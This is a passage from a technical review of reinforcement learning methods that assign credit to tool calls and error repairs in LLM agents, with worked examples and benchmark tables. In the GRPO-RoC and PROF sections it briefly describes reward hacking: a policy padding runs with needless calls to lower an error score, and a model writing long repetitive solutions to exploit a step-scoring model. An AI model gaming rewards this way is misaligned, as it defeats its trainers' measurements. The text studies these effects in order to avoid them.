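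The study by Laskar and colleagues is the most useful check because it covers six sizes of one model generation. They trained each model with GRPO on single requests and scored the format, tool names and arguments of its calls against the reference. The reward came immediately, so training didn't have to identify which of several turns had caused a later success.

| Qwen3 size | Untrained → GRPO (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
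|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.0 → 79.2 | 13.2 | 39% |
| 1.7B | 68.1 → 81.4 | 13.3 | 42% |
| 4B | 76.6 → 83.3 | 6.7 | 29% |
| 8B | 75.3 → 84.4 | 9.1 | 37% |
| 14B | 77.8 → 85.1 | 7.3 | 33% |
| 32B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 7.5 | 35% |

The two smallest models gained the most points even though delayed credit was not a factor. Any training that improves tool use might therefore produce larger gains for small models. On the other two datasets, the gains were much smaller and did not change steadily with model size.

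A model's generation can matter more than its size. TRIAGE's 1.7B model is from the Qwen3 series and its 7B model is from the older Qwen2.5 series, so comparing them mixes the effects of size and generation. In the experiments by Shang and colleagues, the share of failed calls levelled off at a higher value for Qwen2.5-32B than for Qwen3-14B, probably because the newer model had better training before the experiment.

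### An experiment that would isolate size

A controlled test would train at least four sizes of one model generation on the same multi-turn tasks, with the same tools, token limits and number of runs per task. Each size would need three versions of training:

1. GRPO with a binary outcome reward and a shared advantage.
2. The same reward, but with each turn's advantage estimated by restarting the run many times before and after that turn.
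3. The same reward and advantage as in the first version, plus a fixed penalty for each failed call.

If the second version helped small models more than large ones, then poor estimates of what each action contributes would be hurting small models more. If only the third version helped small models more, the cause would be something the outcome reward leaves out, such as errors that the agent always repairs. The restarts would take a lot of compute, but they would not rely on a critic or judge that might work better at one model size than another.

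The test would also have to separate size from skill. One set of runs could use the same tasks for every model, and another could use tasks that each model initially solves about half the time, so that all sizes start with plenty of mixed groups. Researchers could also train a larger model to imitate runs with failed calls until its error and repair rates matched those of a small one. If the gap between sizes then disappeared, the small model's errors would explain the difference, and a small model that made fewer errors should do no worse than a large one.

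Each version would have to be trained several times. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, training each version ten times instead of once would reduce the standard error of the difference between two gains from 4 points to about 1.3. That is enough to detect a gap as large as TRIAGE's on WebShop, but not one as small as TACA's between 1.5B and 7B.

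## Selecting or rewriting successful runs before training

Developers can keep a reward that depends only on the final result and still make training less likely to reinforce mistakes that the agent later fixed. They can sample more runs than an update needs and train mainly on the successful ones with the fewest errors, or they can cut the errors out of a run before the policy learns from it.

### Keeping the cleanest successes

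Shang and colleagues took the first approach after they saw failed tool calls level off under plain GRPO. Their variant, GRPO-RoC (for "resample on correct"), treats each problem as follows:

1. The policy makes 32 attempts, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The algorithm keeps half of the failed runs, chosen at random.
3. It gives each successful run a penalty score for tool errors and bad formatting.
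4. It keeps half of the successful runs, favouring those with low scores.
5. GRPO computes advantages for the 16 remaining runs from their rewards of 0 or 1.

The error part of the score is the share of the run's tool calls that failed. A run without any tool calls gets 0.5, which encourages the model to use the tool. The format part is 0 if the run has one pair of tags marking the final answer and 1 if it has none. Each extra pair adds 1 divided by the number of turns, up to a maximum of 1. A successful run's chance of being kept is inversely proportional to the sum of the two parts, so a run with a score of 0.25 is twice as likely to be kept as one with 0.5. The `gcd` run from the first example had one crash in two calls, so it scores 0.5.

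Failures get no such ranking because Shang and colleagues want the model to see many different ways of failing. This difference in treatment is what discourages errors. Suppose that 20 of the 32 runs succeed, and that half of the successes and half of the failures began with an error that the agent repaired. The error had no effect on the success rate. With 10 successes and 6 failures kept, each success has an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The table compares an even selection with one that keeps only error-free successes:

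| Successes kept | Successes (with error, without) | Failures (with error, without) | Total credit on the error | Total credit on a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even mixture | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only those without errors | 0, 10 | 3, 3 | −3.87 | +3.87 |

A perfect critic would give this error an advantage of zero. GRPO-RoC's selection makes the advantage negative, so it changes what training rewards rather than estimating the error's effect more accurately. The error score can't distinguish between successful runs if they all contain the same share of failed calls.

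Shang and colleagues chose to select among runs instead of explicitly penalizing tool errors, partly to avoid reward hacking. Error-free tool calls don't help a run with a wrong answer, because the algorithm ranks only successful runs. But the error score is the fraction of tool calls that fail, so a successful run could still lower it by adding needless calls that are sure to work. If one call fails, increasing the total from two calls to ten lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1.

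Adding a further score to penalize repetitive text lowered accuracy because it also penalized runs in which the model checked its work by making two similar calls with different inputs.

GRPO-RoC stayed ahead of plain GRPO on AIME 2024 and 2025 throughout 300 training steps. But plain GRPO sampled only 16 runs per problem, and the comparison doesn't include a version that samples 32 runs and keeps 16 at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the scores.

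The extra sampling doubles the number of runs in each 512-problem update from 8,192 to 16,384, and a single step can trigger up to 45,000 tool calls. GRPO-RoC's shorter responses offset some of the added compute. The full training recipe took a week on 64 GPUs and brought a 14-billion-parameter model to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 69.8% on AIME 2025.

### Filtering by agreement between process and outcome

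Bad steps in written reasoning are harder to count than failed tool calls. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) filters mathematics solutions with a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each reasoning step. The method, called the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), selects runs in which the step scores are consistent with whether the final answer is correct.

The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the algorithm keeps four. It averages the step scores within each solution and ranks solutions with right and wrong answers separately. Among those with right answers, it keeps the ones with the highest averages and marks down any with only one step or at least 30. Among those with wrong answers, one version keeps the ones with the lowest averages and another chooses at random. Dropping solutions that have good steps but wrong answers avoids penalizing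 those steps for the failed run.

PROF also keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible. If two of eight solutions are right, it keeps both of them and two wrong ones. The right solutions then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, instead of +1.73 and −0.58 in the full group. Because of this balancing, PROF can't remove a flawed success when a problem has only one or two successes. Ding and colleagues found that flawed successes were most common on these problems.

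The filter is also imprecise. With Claude as the judge, 26% of the correct answers from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model had flawed reasoning. Removing the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from removing a random half. This would lower the share of flawed solutions among those kept from 26% to about 18%.

Even so, filtering usually raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

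| Starting model | GRPO (%) | PROF, ranking right answers only (%) | PROF, ranking both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

When the researchers added the step scores to the reward instead, all three models did worse than under GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored well. Filtering at random, with the same balance of right and wrong answers, was only slightly better than GRPO, so most of PROF's gain on the Qwen models came from the step scores. Claude found flaws in 6% of the right answers from the PROF-trained model and 8% of those from the GRPO-trained model.

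Ye and colleagues kept four solutions per problem but made the filtering stronger by increasing the number sampled from 4 to 8, 12 and 16. Accuracy first rose and then fell. The decline started later when the step scores affected only the correct solutions.

A likely reason is that when a stricter filter keeps only the top few solutions, a larger share of them are ones the scoring model overrated. Training on these solutions then has much the same effect as using the score as a reward, and the policy can learn to exploit the score.

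PROF still did better than GRPO when both used the same amount of computation. This comparison assumes that training on a solution takes three times as much computation as generating it, so discarding half the solutions before training saves a lot. The savings may be smaller for tool-using agents, because most of their training time is spent generating runs.

### Rewriting a failed call

Xu and colleagues published CLEANER in January 2026 as a way to use less compute than sampling twice as many runs. It keeps the number of runs the same and edits each run while the agent is still working on the task. Only a Python error triggers the procedure, so CLEANER doesn't correct a program that executes without errors but computes the wrong thing.

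1. *The failed call.* The agent writes some reasoning and a program, and Python returns an error. The algorithm saves the history from before this turn.
2. *The repair.* The agent sees its failed program and the error message and writes new reasoning and a new program. It has up to three attempts.
3. *The similarity test.* Once a program runs, the algorithm compares its text with that of the failed one. Python's `difflib` library gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5.
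4. *The replacement.* At 0.5 or above, the algorithm keeps the original reasoning and replaces only the program. Below 0.5, it replaces the reasoning too.
5. *The new probabilities.* The algorithm recomputes how likely the policy was to write the new program given the edited history.

The agent then continues from the edited history, in which the error never happened.

The missing import in the `gcd` problem leads to a replacement of the code alone. The agent's reasoning is "I will test each number with gcd", and its first program is:

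```python
print(sum(gcd(n, 84) == 1 for n in range(1, 1000)))
```

The repaired program has one more line:

```python
from math import gcd
print(sum(gcd(n, 84) == 1 for n in range(1, 1000)))
```

The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both programs. All 51 characters of the first program reappear in the second, which has 72, so the similarity is 102/123, or about 0.83. The edited run contains the original reasoning followed by the working program.

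For a replacement of the reasoning too, suppose the agent had written "SymPy has a function that counts these numbers" and called a function that doesn't exist:

```python
import sympy
print(sympy.count_coprime(84, 999))
```

After the error, it reasons that a number shares a factor with 84 only if 2, 3 or 7 divides it, and writes:

```python
total = 0
for n in range(1, 1000):
    if n % 2 and n % 3 and n % 7:
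        total += 1
print(total)
```

The similarity is now about 0.19. If the algorithm kept the old reasoning, the run would contain a plan to use a SymPy function followed by a program that uses a loop. The algorithm therefore replaces the whole failed turn with the new reasoning and program.

The last step, recomputing the probabilities, matters because the update weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to a recorded old one. CLEANER clips that ratio below 0.8 and above 1.28. Suppose the policy gave the first token of the import line a probability of 0.95 after the error message, but only 0.3 without it. If the algorithm recorded 0.95, the ratio would start at 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32. The token would then count at about a third of its proper weight if the advantage were positive, and clipping would remove it from the update if the advantage were negative. Recording 0.3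 makes the ratio start at 1, so the token gets its full weight.

### The bias in rewritten runs

Recomputing the probabilities does not make the rewritten runs typical of the policy. The policy gradient assumes that actions appear in training as often as the policy chooses them. In the earlier worked example, the agent's first call is wrong 40% of the time, it repairs 80% of its errors, and it succeeds 60% of the time after a correct or repaired call. If rewriting turns each repaired error into a correct first call, the training data change as follows:

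| | Original runs | Rewritten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that show a correct first call | 60% | 92% |
| Runs that show an error | 40% | 8% |
| Success rate of runs that show an error | 48% | 0% |
| Average advantage of the error | −0.072 | −0.552 |
| Share of runs × advantage | −0.029 | −0.044 |

The bias is partly useful. An error gets positive credit almost half the time in the original runs, but its credit is always negative in the rewritten runs, because it appears there only when the agent failed to repair it. On average, training on the rewritten runs pushes against the error about 1.5 times as strongly, with much less noise (last row).

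But the bias doesn't discourage an error that the agent always repairs, because every rewritten run then shows a correct first call, whether the run succeeds or fails. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so on average training doesn't make the correct call more likely relative to the error. Rewriting prevents chance from reinforcing the error but doesn't systematically discourage it. GRPO-RoC does discourage it, because it removes errors from successes and leaves them in failures. CLEANER could still reduce such errors indirectly, for example if a cleaner history makes runs with working code more likely to succeed.

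A second bias comes from the text of the repair. The agent wrote the repair after reading an error message, and its reasoning may refer to that error ("that function does not exist, so I will use a loop"). After the algorithm deletes the error, the sentence refers to something that is no longer there. If the run succeeds, training still makes the model more likely to write such sentences when nothing has gone wrong.

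The similarity test can also misclassify a repair, because a complete rewrite of a program may follow the same plan and a small edit may depend on an idea missing from the old reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that results varied little with the threshold and recommend values from 0.5 to 1. Higher values replace the reasoning more often.

### How much CLEANER improves accuracy

Xu and colleagues compared CLEANER with the same training without rewriting. The baseline used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The rollback procedure can also run at test time, when it gives the agent a clean history after each repaired error. CLEANER's headline scores use it, so the table also shows the scores with it switched off. All of them are for Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

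| Version | Learning rate | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 66.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 26.6 |
| CLEANER, rollback on | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 72.7 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 26.8 |
| CLEANER, rollback off | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 72.1 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 26.6 |
| Baseline | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 66.9 | 63.3 | – | – |
| CLEANER, rollback on | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 70.8 | 64.2 | – | – |

On AIME 2025, CLEANER beats the baseline by 7.7 points with the rollback on and 5.2 points with it off, so about a third of the gain comes from the rollback and the rest from training. At the lower learning rate, the baseline does much better, and CLEANER leads by only 0.9 points even with the rollback on.

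The fairest comparison is between the best baseline score and CLEANER's best score without the rollback. The gap is 1.3 points on AIME 2025, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam, and 5.2 points on AIME 2024. Together, these results suggest a real but modest benefit, though the scores have no error bars. CLEANER may also tolerate a high learning rate better than the baseline does, which would be useful in itself.

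The programming results are also uneven. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 54.9% on all of LiveCodeBench, but on version 6 alone it rose by only 0.2 points with the rollback and not at all without it.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 44.6% on AIME 2024, from 27.3% to 31.0% on AIME 2025 and from 35.9% to 40.0% on GPQA, but it hardly changed on version 6 of LiveCodeBench.

Xu and colleagues also report that CLEANER matched DemyAgent-4B, an earlier agent built on the same model, in 250 training steps instead of 750. CLEANER scored higher on GPQA and the full LiveCodeBench, about the same on AIME 2024, and 2.9 points lower on AIME 2025.

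The evidence that the model learned to make fewer mistakes is weaker. The number of failed calls in training runs fell sharply, but part of that fall occurred because the rollback deletes repaired errors from those runs. The test with the rollback off measured accuracy and running time but not how often the model's first call failed.

### Discarded errors as negative examples

CLEANER discards the failed programs, although each is paired with a working version that shows what was wrong. Xu and colleagues tried training on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. They applied DPO only to the tool call text and combined it with GRPO at every update.

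The model became slightly better at repairing code, but its success rate on hard problems did not improve, and training later collapsed. The researchers suggest that most failed calls in a well-trained agent come from faulty reasoning rather than coding errors. Penalising only the code separates it from the reasoning and may discourage the model from writing complex programs.

The similarity between a failed program and its repair could also be part of the problem. The two often differ by only one line, so lowering the probability of one may lower that of the other. Deng and colleagues found that penalising a search query can make a nearly identical query in a successful run less likely.

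### Whether agents need practice at recovery

The main objection to cleaning up runs is that the model gets less training in what to do just after an error. GRPO-RoC often drops a repair together with the error that made it necessary. CLEANER keeps the repair but trains the model to write it without first seeing an error message.

This practice may account for much of what outcome rewards teach. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained models outperformed untrained ones mainly in the actions they chose after errors. The trained models also chose better actions only in the later stages of a run.

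The value of recovering from errors depends on whether the agent can avoid them. In a hypothetical example, two agents each make one critical tool call per run. The careful agent makes an error in 5% of runs and repairs 40% of those errors, so it loses 3% of its runs to unrepaired errors. The resilient agent makes an error in 30% of runs and repairs 80% of those errors, so it loses 6%.

Suppose the tool itself also fails 20% of the time, for example because a server is down, and that the agents recover from these failures as often as from their own errors. The careful agent then encounters a failure of either kind in 24% of its runs and loses 14.4% of all its runs, compared with 44% and 8.8% for the resilient agent. Removing errors from training is therefore safer with a Python interpreter, where most failures are the agent's own, than with websites and online services.

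Xu and colleagues accept part of the objection. For their 7-billion-parameter model, they rewrote 70% of the runs and left the rest unchanged so that the model would keep its ability to debug. They did not compare this mixture with other proportions, so its benefit is unknown.

A model trained with GRPO-RoC can evidently still recover from some errors. Shang and colleagues show a run in which their trained model's program crashed with a SymPy error. The model traced the crash to the way it had tested for a zero remainder, wrote a simpler test and solved the problem. One run doesn't show how often this happens. Researchers could measure that by inserting the same errors into runs by models trained with and without GRPO-RoC's filter and counting the repairs.

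Training can teach a model both to avoid errors and to repair them, because the two decisions occur in different situations. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a method that keeps a mistake in the text the model reads but computes the training loss only on the recovery that follows. The model then learns how to continue after the mistake without becoming more likely to make it. The method uses supervised training on successful recoveries, but the same idea works in reinforcement learning.

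### Training recovery deliberately

Fission-GRPO, by Zhang and colleagues, samples several recoveries from one failed call. The failed call is part of the prompt for those recoveries, so training on them can't reinforce it, but it can still receive a negative advantage when the algorithm trains on the original attempts. Fission-GRPO uses the most recent errors first because they best reflect what the current policy gets wrong.

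Each of its training examples is a single decision in a longer conversation. The reward depends on the call's format, its length and its match with a reference call, so it is not a pure outcome reward. The experiments therefore test whether practice in recovery helps, but not how to credit early actions for a distant result.

On BFCL, Qwen3-8B's recovery rate, the share of tasks it completes after at least one error, was 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. The share it completed without any error was also higher, by 1.75 points, so practice in recovery did not make the agent worse at getting calls right the first time.

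Much of the gain depends on the error messages. When a call has the right format but the wrong content, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the message after seeing the correct call. The researchers compared these messages with a fixed one that only asks the agent to check its call:

| Model | GRPO (%) | Fixed message (%) | Specific messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
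| Qwen3-4B | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

The fixed message accounts for less than a third of the gain at every size. The rest may come from better practice or from information about the right answer. Human raters judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages did not reveal the answer. But one of the paper's examples of an acceptable message is "parameter status expects value OPEN", which tells the agent exactly what to write.

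More computation does not explain Fission-GRPO's advantage over GRPO, because it scored higher when both methods had the same number of updates. With 432 updates each, Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and GRPO 41.75%. With 312 updates each, the scores were 46.12% and 43.75%.

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recover from its mistakes using a pure outcome reward. The agent works in a Linux terminal, where a mistake can leave behind broken files or wrong settings. When a run fails, the algorithm saves the state of the machine and the history of commands. In a later update, the agent gets 16 new attempts from that point. The only feedback it gets about the previous attempt is that it failed, and the reward for each new attempt depends on whether it completes the original task. Each update combines eight groups of ordinary attempts with two groups of recovery attempts.

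The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 20.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Supervised training on recoveries by a stronger model raised this to 25.8%. Plain GRPO reached 28.0%, and GRPO with recovery attempts reached 34.8%, solving about six more tasks than plain GRPO. If plain GRPO trained on only the eight ordinary groups, some of this gain may come from the additional runs.

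Xie and colleagues then sorted the agent's errors into five types: planning, tool use, implementation, verification, and management of time and other resources. The recovery rate was higher than under plain GRPO for every type, but it was at most 32% for all types except tool use.

Practice in recovery does not by itself make the first attempt more careful, so Zhu and colleagues vary the number of turns the agent has. Their method, BudgetMix, picks a limit for each group of runs, from 10% to 100% of the usual maximum, and tells the agent how many turns remain. The reward does not change. An early error often makes the run fail when the limit is tight, so the outcome reward discourages such errors. The agent can still practise repairs in runs with a generous limit.

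They tested Qwen3-4B on a programming task with several attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight runs succeeded:

| Training | Solved with 25% of the turns (%) | Solved with all the turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| GRPO with the full limit | 29.2 | 59.0 |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 38.1 | 61.2 |

When turns were scarce, the model trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than the untrained model. BudgetMix reversed this without lowering the score at the full turn limit. The average quality of individual steps declined under ordinary training but stayed level or rose slightly with BudgetMix. Across four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised scores by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and slightly over one point with all of them.

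## Estimating what each action contributed to the outcome

Selecting runs, rewriting them and practising recovery all change what the policy trains on, but most of these methods still give every action in a run the same advantage. Other methods estimate an advantage for each action by comparing actions taken in the same state, restarting the agent before and after an action, or predicting how the chance of success changes during a run. When the reward depends only on success, they all try to estimate the chance of success after the action minus the chance before it.

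### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng and colleagues introduced Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) in 2025. It relies on the fact that runs on one task often pass through the same state. In ALFWorld, for example, several runs may reach the same closed fridge and then do different things. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, summarise the method as follows:

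1. For each step $t$ of run $i$, the algorithm computes a discounted return $G_{i,t}$. If the only reward $R_i$ comes at the end, this is $\gamma^k R_i$, where $k$ is the number of further steps in the run.
2. It collects all the steps that start from the same state $s$ and finds the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of their returns.
3. It scores each step against the others in that state and adds the result, with a weight $\omega$, to the run's ordinary GRPO advantage:

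$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \omega\,\frac{G_{i,t} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Suppose four runs reach the same state and the discount is 0.95. Two take the correct action and succeed after three further steps. The other two make an error, but one repairs it and succeeds after five further steps, while the other fails. The mean return of the four runs is 0.62.

| Action | Result | Return | Return minus mean | After division |
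|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (two runs) | Success after 3 steps | 0.86 | +0.24 | +0.65 |
| Error | Success after 5 steps | 0.77 | +0.15 | +0.42 |
| Error | Failure | 0 | −0.62 | −1.72 |

The repaired error still gets positive credit, not much less than the correct action gets, because GiGPO scores each step by how its own run ended. When both errors are in the data, their credit averages −0.65 after division, so the comparison discourages the error.

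All runs on a task share the starting state, so GiGPO can always compare their first actions. But without a discount, this comparison gives the same numbers as GRPO, because the runs and rewards are the same. GiGPO is more useful later in a run, where it uses a baseline for the current state. In the earlier worked example, it compares a repair with other responses to the error, so the baseline is close to 0.48 instead of GRPO's 0.552.

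GiGPO beat GRPO in the original experiments, whose figures Tan and colleagues reproduce. With Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO solved 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 72.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

Both benchmarks suit the method because they have a limited number of rooms, objects and pages, so states often recur. If a state occurs only once in a group, the mean return for that state is just that one return, so the extra term is zero and the action keeps its GRPO advantage. An agent that writes programs may rarely see the same output twice. Matching states more loosely would produce more comparisons, but worse ones. GiGPO already ignores how the agent reached a state, so it may compare an agent that has just repaired an error with one that never made it.

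### Small comparison groups

Even when a state recurs, an action may have been tried there only once. Li and colleagues describe a state that eight runs reach. Seven runs take action A and six of them succeed, while the eighth takes action B and succeeds. Ignoring the discount, GiGPO gives each success +0.38 and the failure −2.65. The total is −0.38 for A and +0.38 for B, so training shifts probability from an action that succeeded six times out of seven to one that was tried once.

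Such uneven evidence becomes more common as the policy increasingly repeats certain actions. The share of repeated states with this imbalance rose from 9% to 28% during training. To address this, the researchers propose Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), which makes two changes.

First, it scores actions instead of single steps. It ignores differences in wording, averages the returns of all the steps that took the same action, and pulls each average towards the mean for the state:

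$$\text{adjusted average} = \mu_s + \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,(\bar{G} - \mu_s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the action occurred in that state, $\bar{G}$ is its average return, and $\kappa$ is 2 in the experiments. The algorithm then standardises these adjusted averages across the actions in the state.

Second, it multiplies the result by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the choice of action explains most of the variation in returns and low when runs that took the same action had very different returns. It is also slightly lower when the state has few visits.

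In the four-run example, both errors now get the same score. With the adjusted averages, the correct action scores +1 and the error scores −1. Multiplying by the weight, about 0.41, gives the repaired error −0.41 instead of +0.42. The run's GRPO advantage is still added to this score, so the total can remain positive in a successful run.

In the example with A and B, the weight matters more than the adjusted average. The adjustment lowers B's estimated success rate from 100% to 92%, close to A's adjusted rate of 86%, but standardising the gap still gives B a value of +1.34. The weight of 0.02 reduces that to about +0.03. These figures follow the paper's main formulas, but the experiments also set a reliability floor for some states, so the weights in training may have differed.

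With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECPO had a success rate of 92.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.5% for GiGPO, and 71.9% on WebShop, compared with 64.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were only 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop. Each result is an average over three seeds. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, each of ECPO's two changes added about two points alone, and both together added 5.2.

### Averaging identical steps

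*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated steps in a simpler way. It starts with GRPO's advantages and looks for steps that several runs share. Two steps match if they have the same recent history, action and result. SALT gives all matching steps the average of their advantages and leaves the advantages of the remaining steps unchanged.

The paper argues that this helps when agents make mistakes and recover. If some runs recover from a shared error and others don't, the error's credit is the average of those runs' outcomes, while a repair that occurs only in successful runs keeps its full credit.

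The group of eight `gcd` attempts from earlier shows a limit of this argument. Two successes and one failure began with the same kind of faulty program. If the three programs matched, SALT would give each one their average, +0.09, instead of +0.77 for the successes and −1.29 for the failure. The total would still be +0.26, so training would still favour the faulty program. If the matching steps also had the same tokens and context, averaging would not change the first update.

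Matching steps usually contain different reasoning, so averaging across them keeps one run's lucky ending from making its wording more likely than another run's. This reduces noise, but it can't correct a group in which an error happened to be followed by good outcomes.

On AppWorld, SALT raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate on the standard test set from 61.5% to 66.2%. On the harder set, the paper's results table shows a rise from 36.3% to 36.8%, but its text gives a lower baseline and a gain of 6.7 points. Steps rarely match exactly in AppWorld, so the researchers matched them by similarity of meaning.

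The amount of history compared also matters. Matching on only the latest step merged situations that differed in important ways, while requiring five matching steps left few matches to average. SALT also needs enough runs to find matches. On ALFWorld, it did slightly worse than GRPO with groups of four runs and better with groups of eight or more.

### Mixing credit for the run and the step

GiGPO adds credit for the whole run to credit for each step in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, which changes the proportions at each step according to how surprising the model's output was.

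For each turn, GACA takes the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote and divides it by the average for the whole run. This gives a score $c_t$, which is above 1 for unusually improbable outputs. The final advantage is

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A_t^{\text{run}} + \lambda_t A_t^{\text{state}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

A turn of average surprise therefore gets 75% of its credit from the comparison within its state. The idea is that an uncertain model is more likely to be choosing between different actions, which makes this comparison more useful. In a check on 64 states, fresh samples led to different actions 17.9% of the time for the more surprising turns and 10.4% for the less surprising ones.

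Surprise does not reliably identify habitual mistakes, however. A model that confidently leaves out an import every time would get a low surprise score for that turn, so the faulty program would receive more of the run's shared credit. GACA's treatment of unique states also has a weakness, because it compares their discounted returns with those of all steps on the same task. In a successful run, later steps have higher returns regardless of what they contributed.

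On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 96.9% with GACA, 93.1% with the best fixed mixture, and about 85% with only the run or only the state. Shuffling the scores within each run lowered GACA's result to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which turns get which weights. The 96.9% comes from one trained model, at the checkpoint that did best on the evaluation tasks. The final checkpoint scored 96.1%, so choosing the best one added only 0.8 points, but another training run could differ by more.

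### Sampling fresh continuations

Running the agent again from the same point measures an action's effect more directly. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues published in 2025, does this for steps of written reasoning. It samples $K$ continuations from the situation before a step and $K$ from the situation after it, and takes the difference in average reward:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{after}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{before}}$$

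This estimate is correct on average if the continuations come from the current policy and start in exactly the recorded situation. It doesn't need a critic or recurring states. It also doesn't depend on how the original run ended, so an early error gets no credit if that run later succeeded by luck.

The method takes a lot of computation for agents. Running eight continuations from every turn of a 30-turn run, at an average of 15 turns each, would add about 3,600 turns, or 120 times the length of the original run.

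The environment must also return to its earlier state. For a written solution, restoring the text so far is enough, but an agent may have changed files, filled a shopping basket or sent a message. A simulator can save such a state or replay the actions that led to it, but a live service often can't.

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), by Guo and colleagues, reduces computation by estimating values only at the boundaries of longer segments. Its chain version samples continuations at fixed points along a run, while its tree version branches several runs from a shared beginning and compares them.

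Even with fresh continuations, small effects are hard to measure, so this kind of sampling is better at finding decisive actions than minor mistakes. The error in the worked example lowers the chance of success by 0.072, from 0.552 to 0.48. With eight continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, more than three times the effect. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect takes about 96 continuations on each side. A repair that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.95 is much easier to detect, because the effect is 0.75 and eight continuations on each side give a standard error of about 0.16.

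### Testing one suspected decision

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROVER, which works within that limit by testing only one part of one run. It applies to groups in which some runs, but fewer than half, succeed.

1. A judge model reads a successful run and searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties. It then picks a segment of up to four turns in which the successful run avoided or solved them.
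2. The algorithm restores the environment before and after the segment and samples eight continuations from each point.
3. If the continuations after the segment succeed more often, it adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token the model wrote in the segment. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The judge selects which actions to examine, and their credit is calculated from the continuations. A poor selection wastes samples but does not directly set the reward.

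PROVER can't penalize a mistake, because it adds only positive credit and only in successful runs. If the judge picks a segment that repairs an earlier error, the repair gets a bonus and the error keeps its shared advantage. If the segment contains both the error and the repair, both get the bonus. Ignoring negative results also biases the credit upward. When the success rate is near 50%, a segment with no effect gets an average bonus of about 0.1 by chance.

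Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and Search-QA. The table shows average scores on the three benchmarks and the cost of a training step for the 4B model on ALFWorld:

| Method | Average at 2B (%) | Average at 4B (%) | Thousands of tokens per step | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 | 237 | 3.4 |
| GRPO with extra runs | 53.6 | 59.8 | – | – |
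| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 | – | – |
| SPO, tree version | 42.4 | 60.4 | 153 | 7.2 |
| SPO, chain version | 50.5 | 60.6 | 421 | 6.7 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 | 243 | 3.7 |

GRPO with extra runs used as many additional samples as PROVER, so sampling alone does not explain the gain. PROVER adds little overhead on ALFWorld, probably because the 4B model ends up solving over 90% of the tasks, which leaves few groups that qualify. On Search-QA, PROVER generated 17% more tokens than GRPO and took 62% longer per step.

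Choosing a good segment matters. When the researchers picked segments at random, 19.5% of them on Search-QA got a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of the segments the judge chose. With random segments, the 4B model averaged 59.7%, no better than with GRPO.

A stronger judge did not help, though. The average score was 62.4% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, two points lower than with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Either the larger model chose less useful segments or training runs vary by about that much. The reported scores are averages of three evaluations, which don't show how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

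### Learned critics

A critic, which PPO already uses, learns from all the runs and can then predict the value of any situation without sampling continuations. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai et al., 2026) tested whether a PPO critic can tell good actions from bad ones in ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers sampled several actions from the same point in a run, completed the run several times after each action, and compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the measured rewards.

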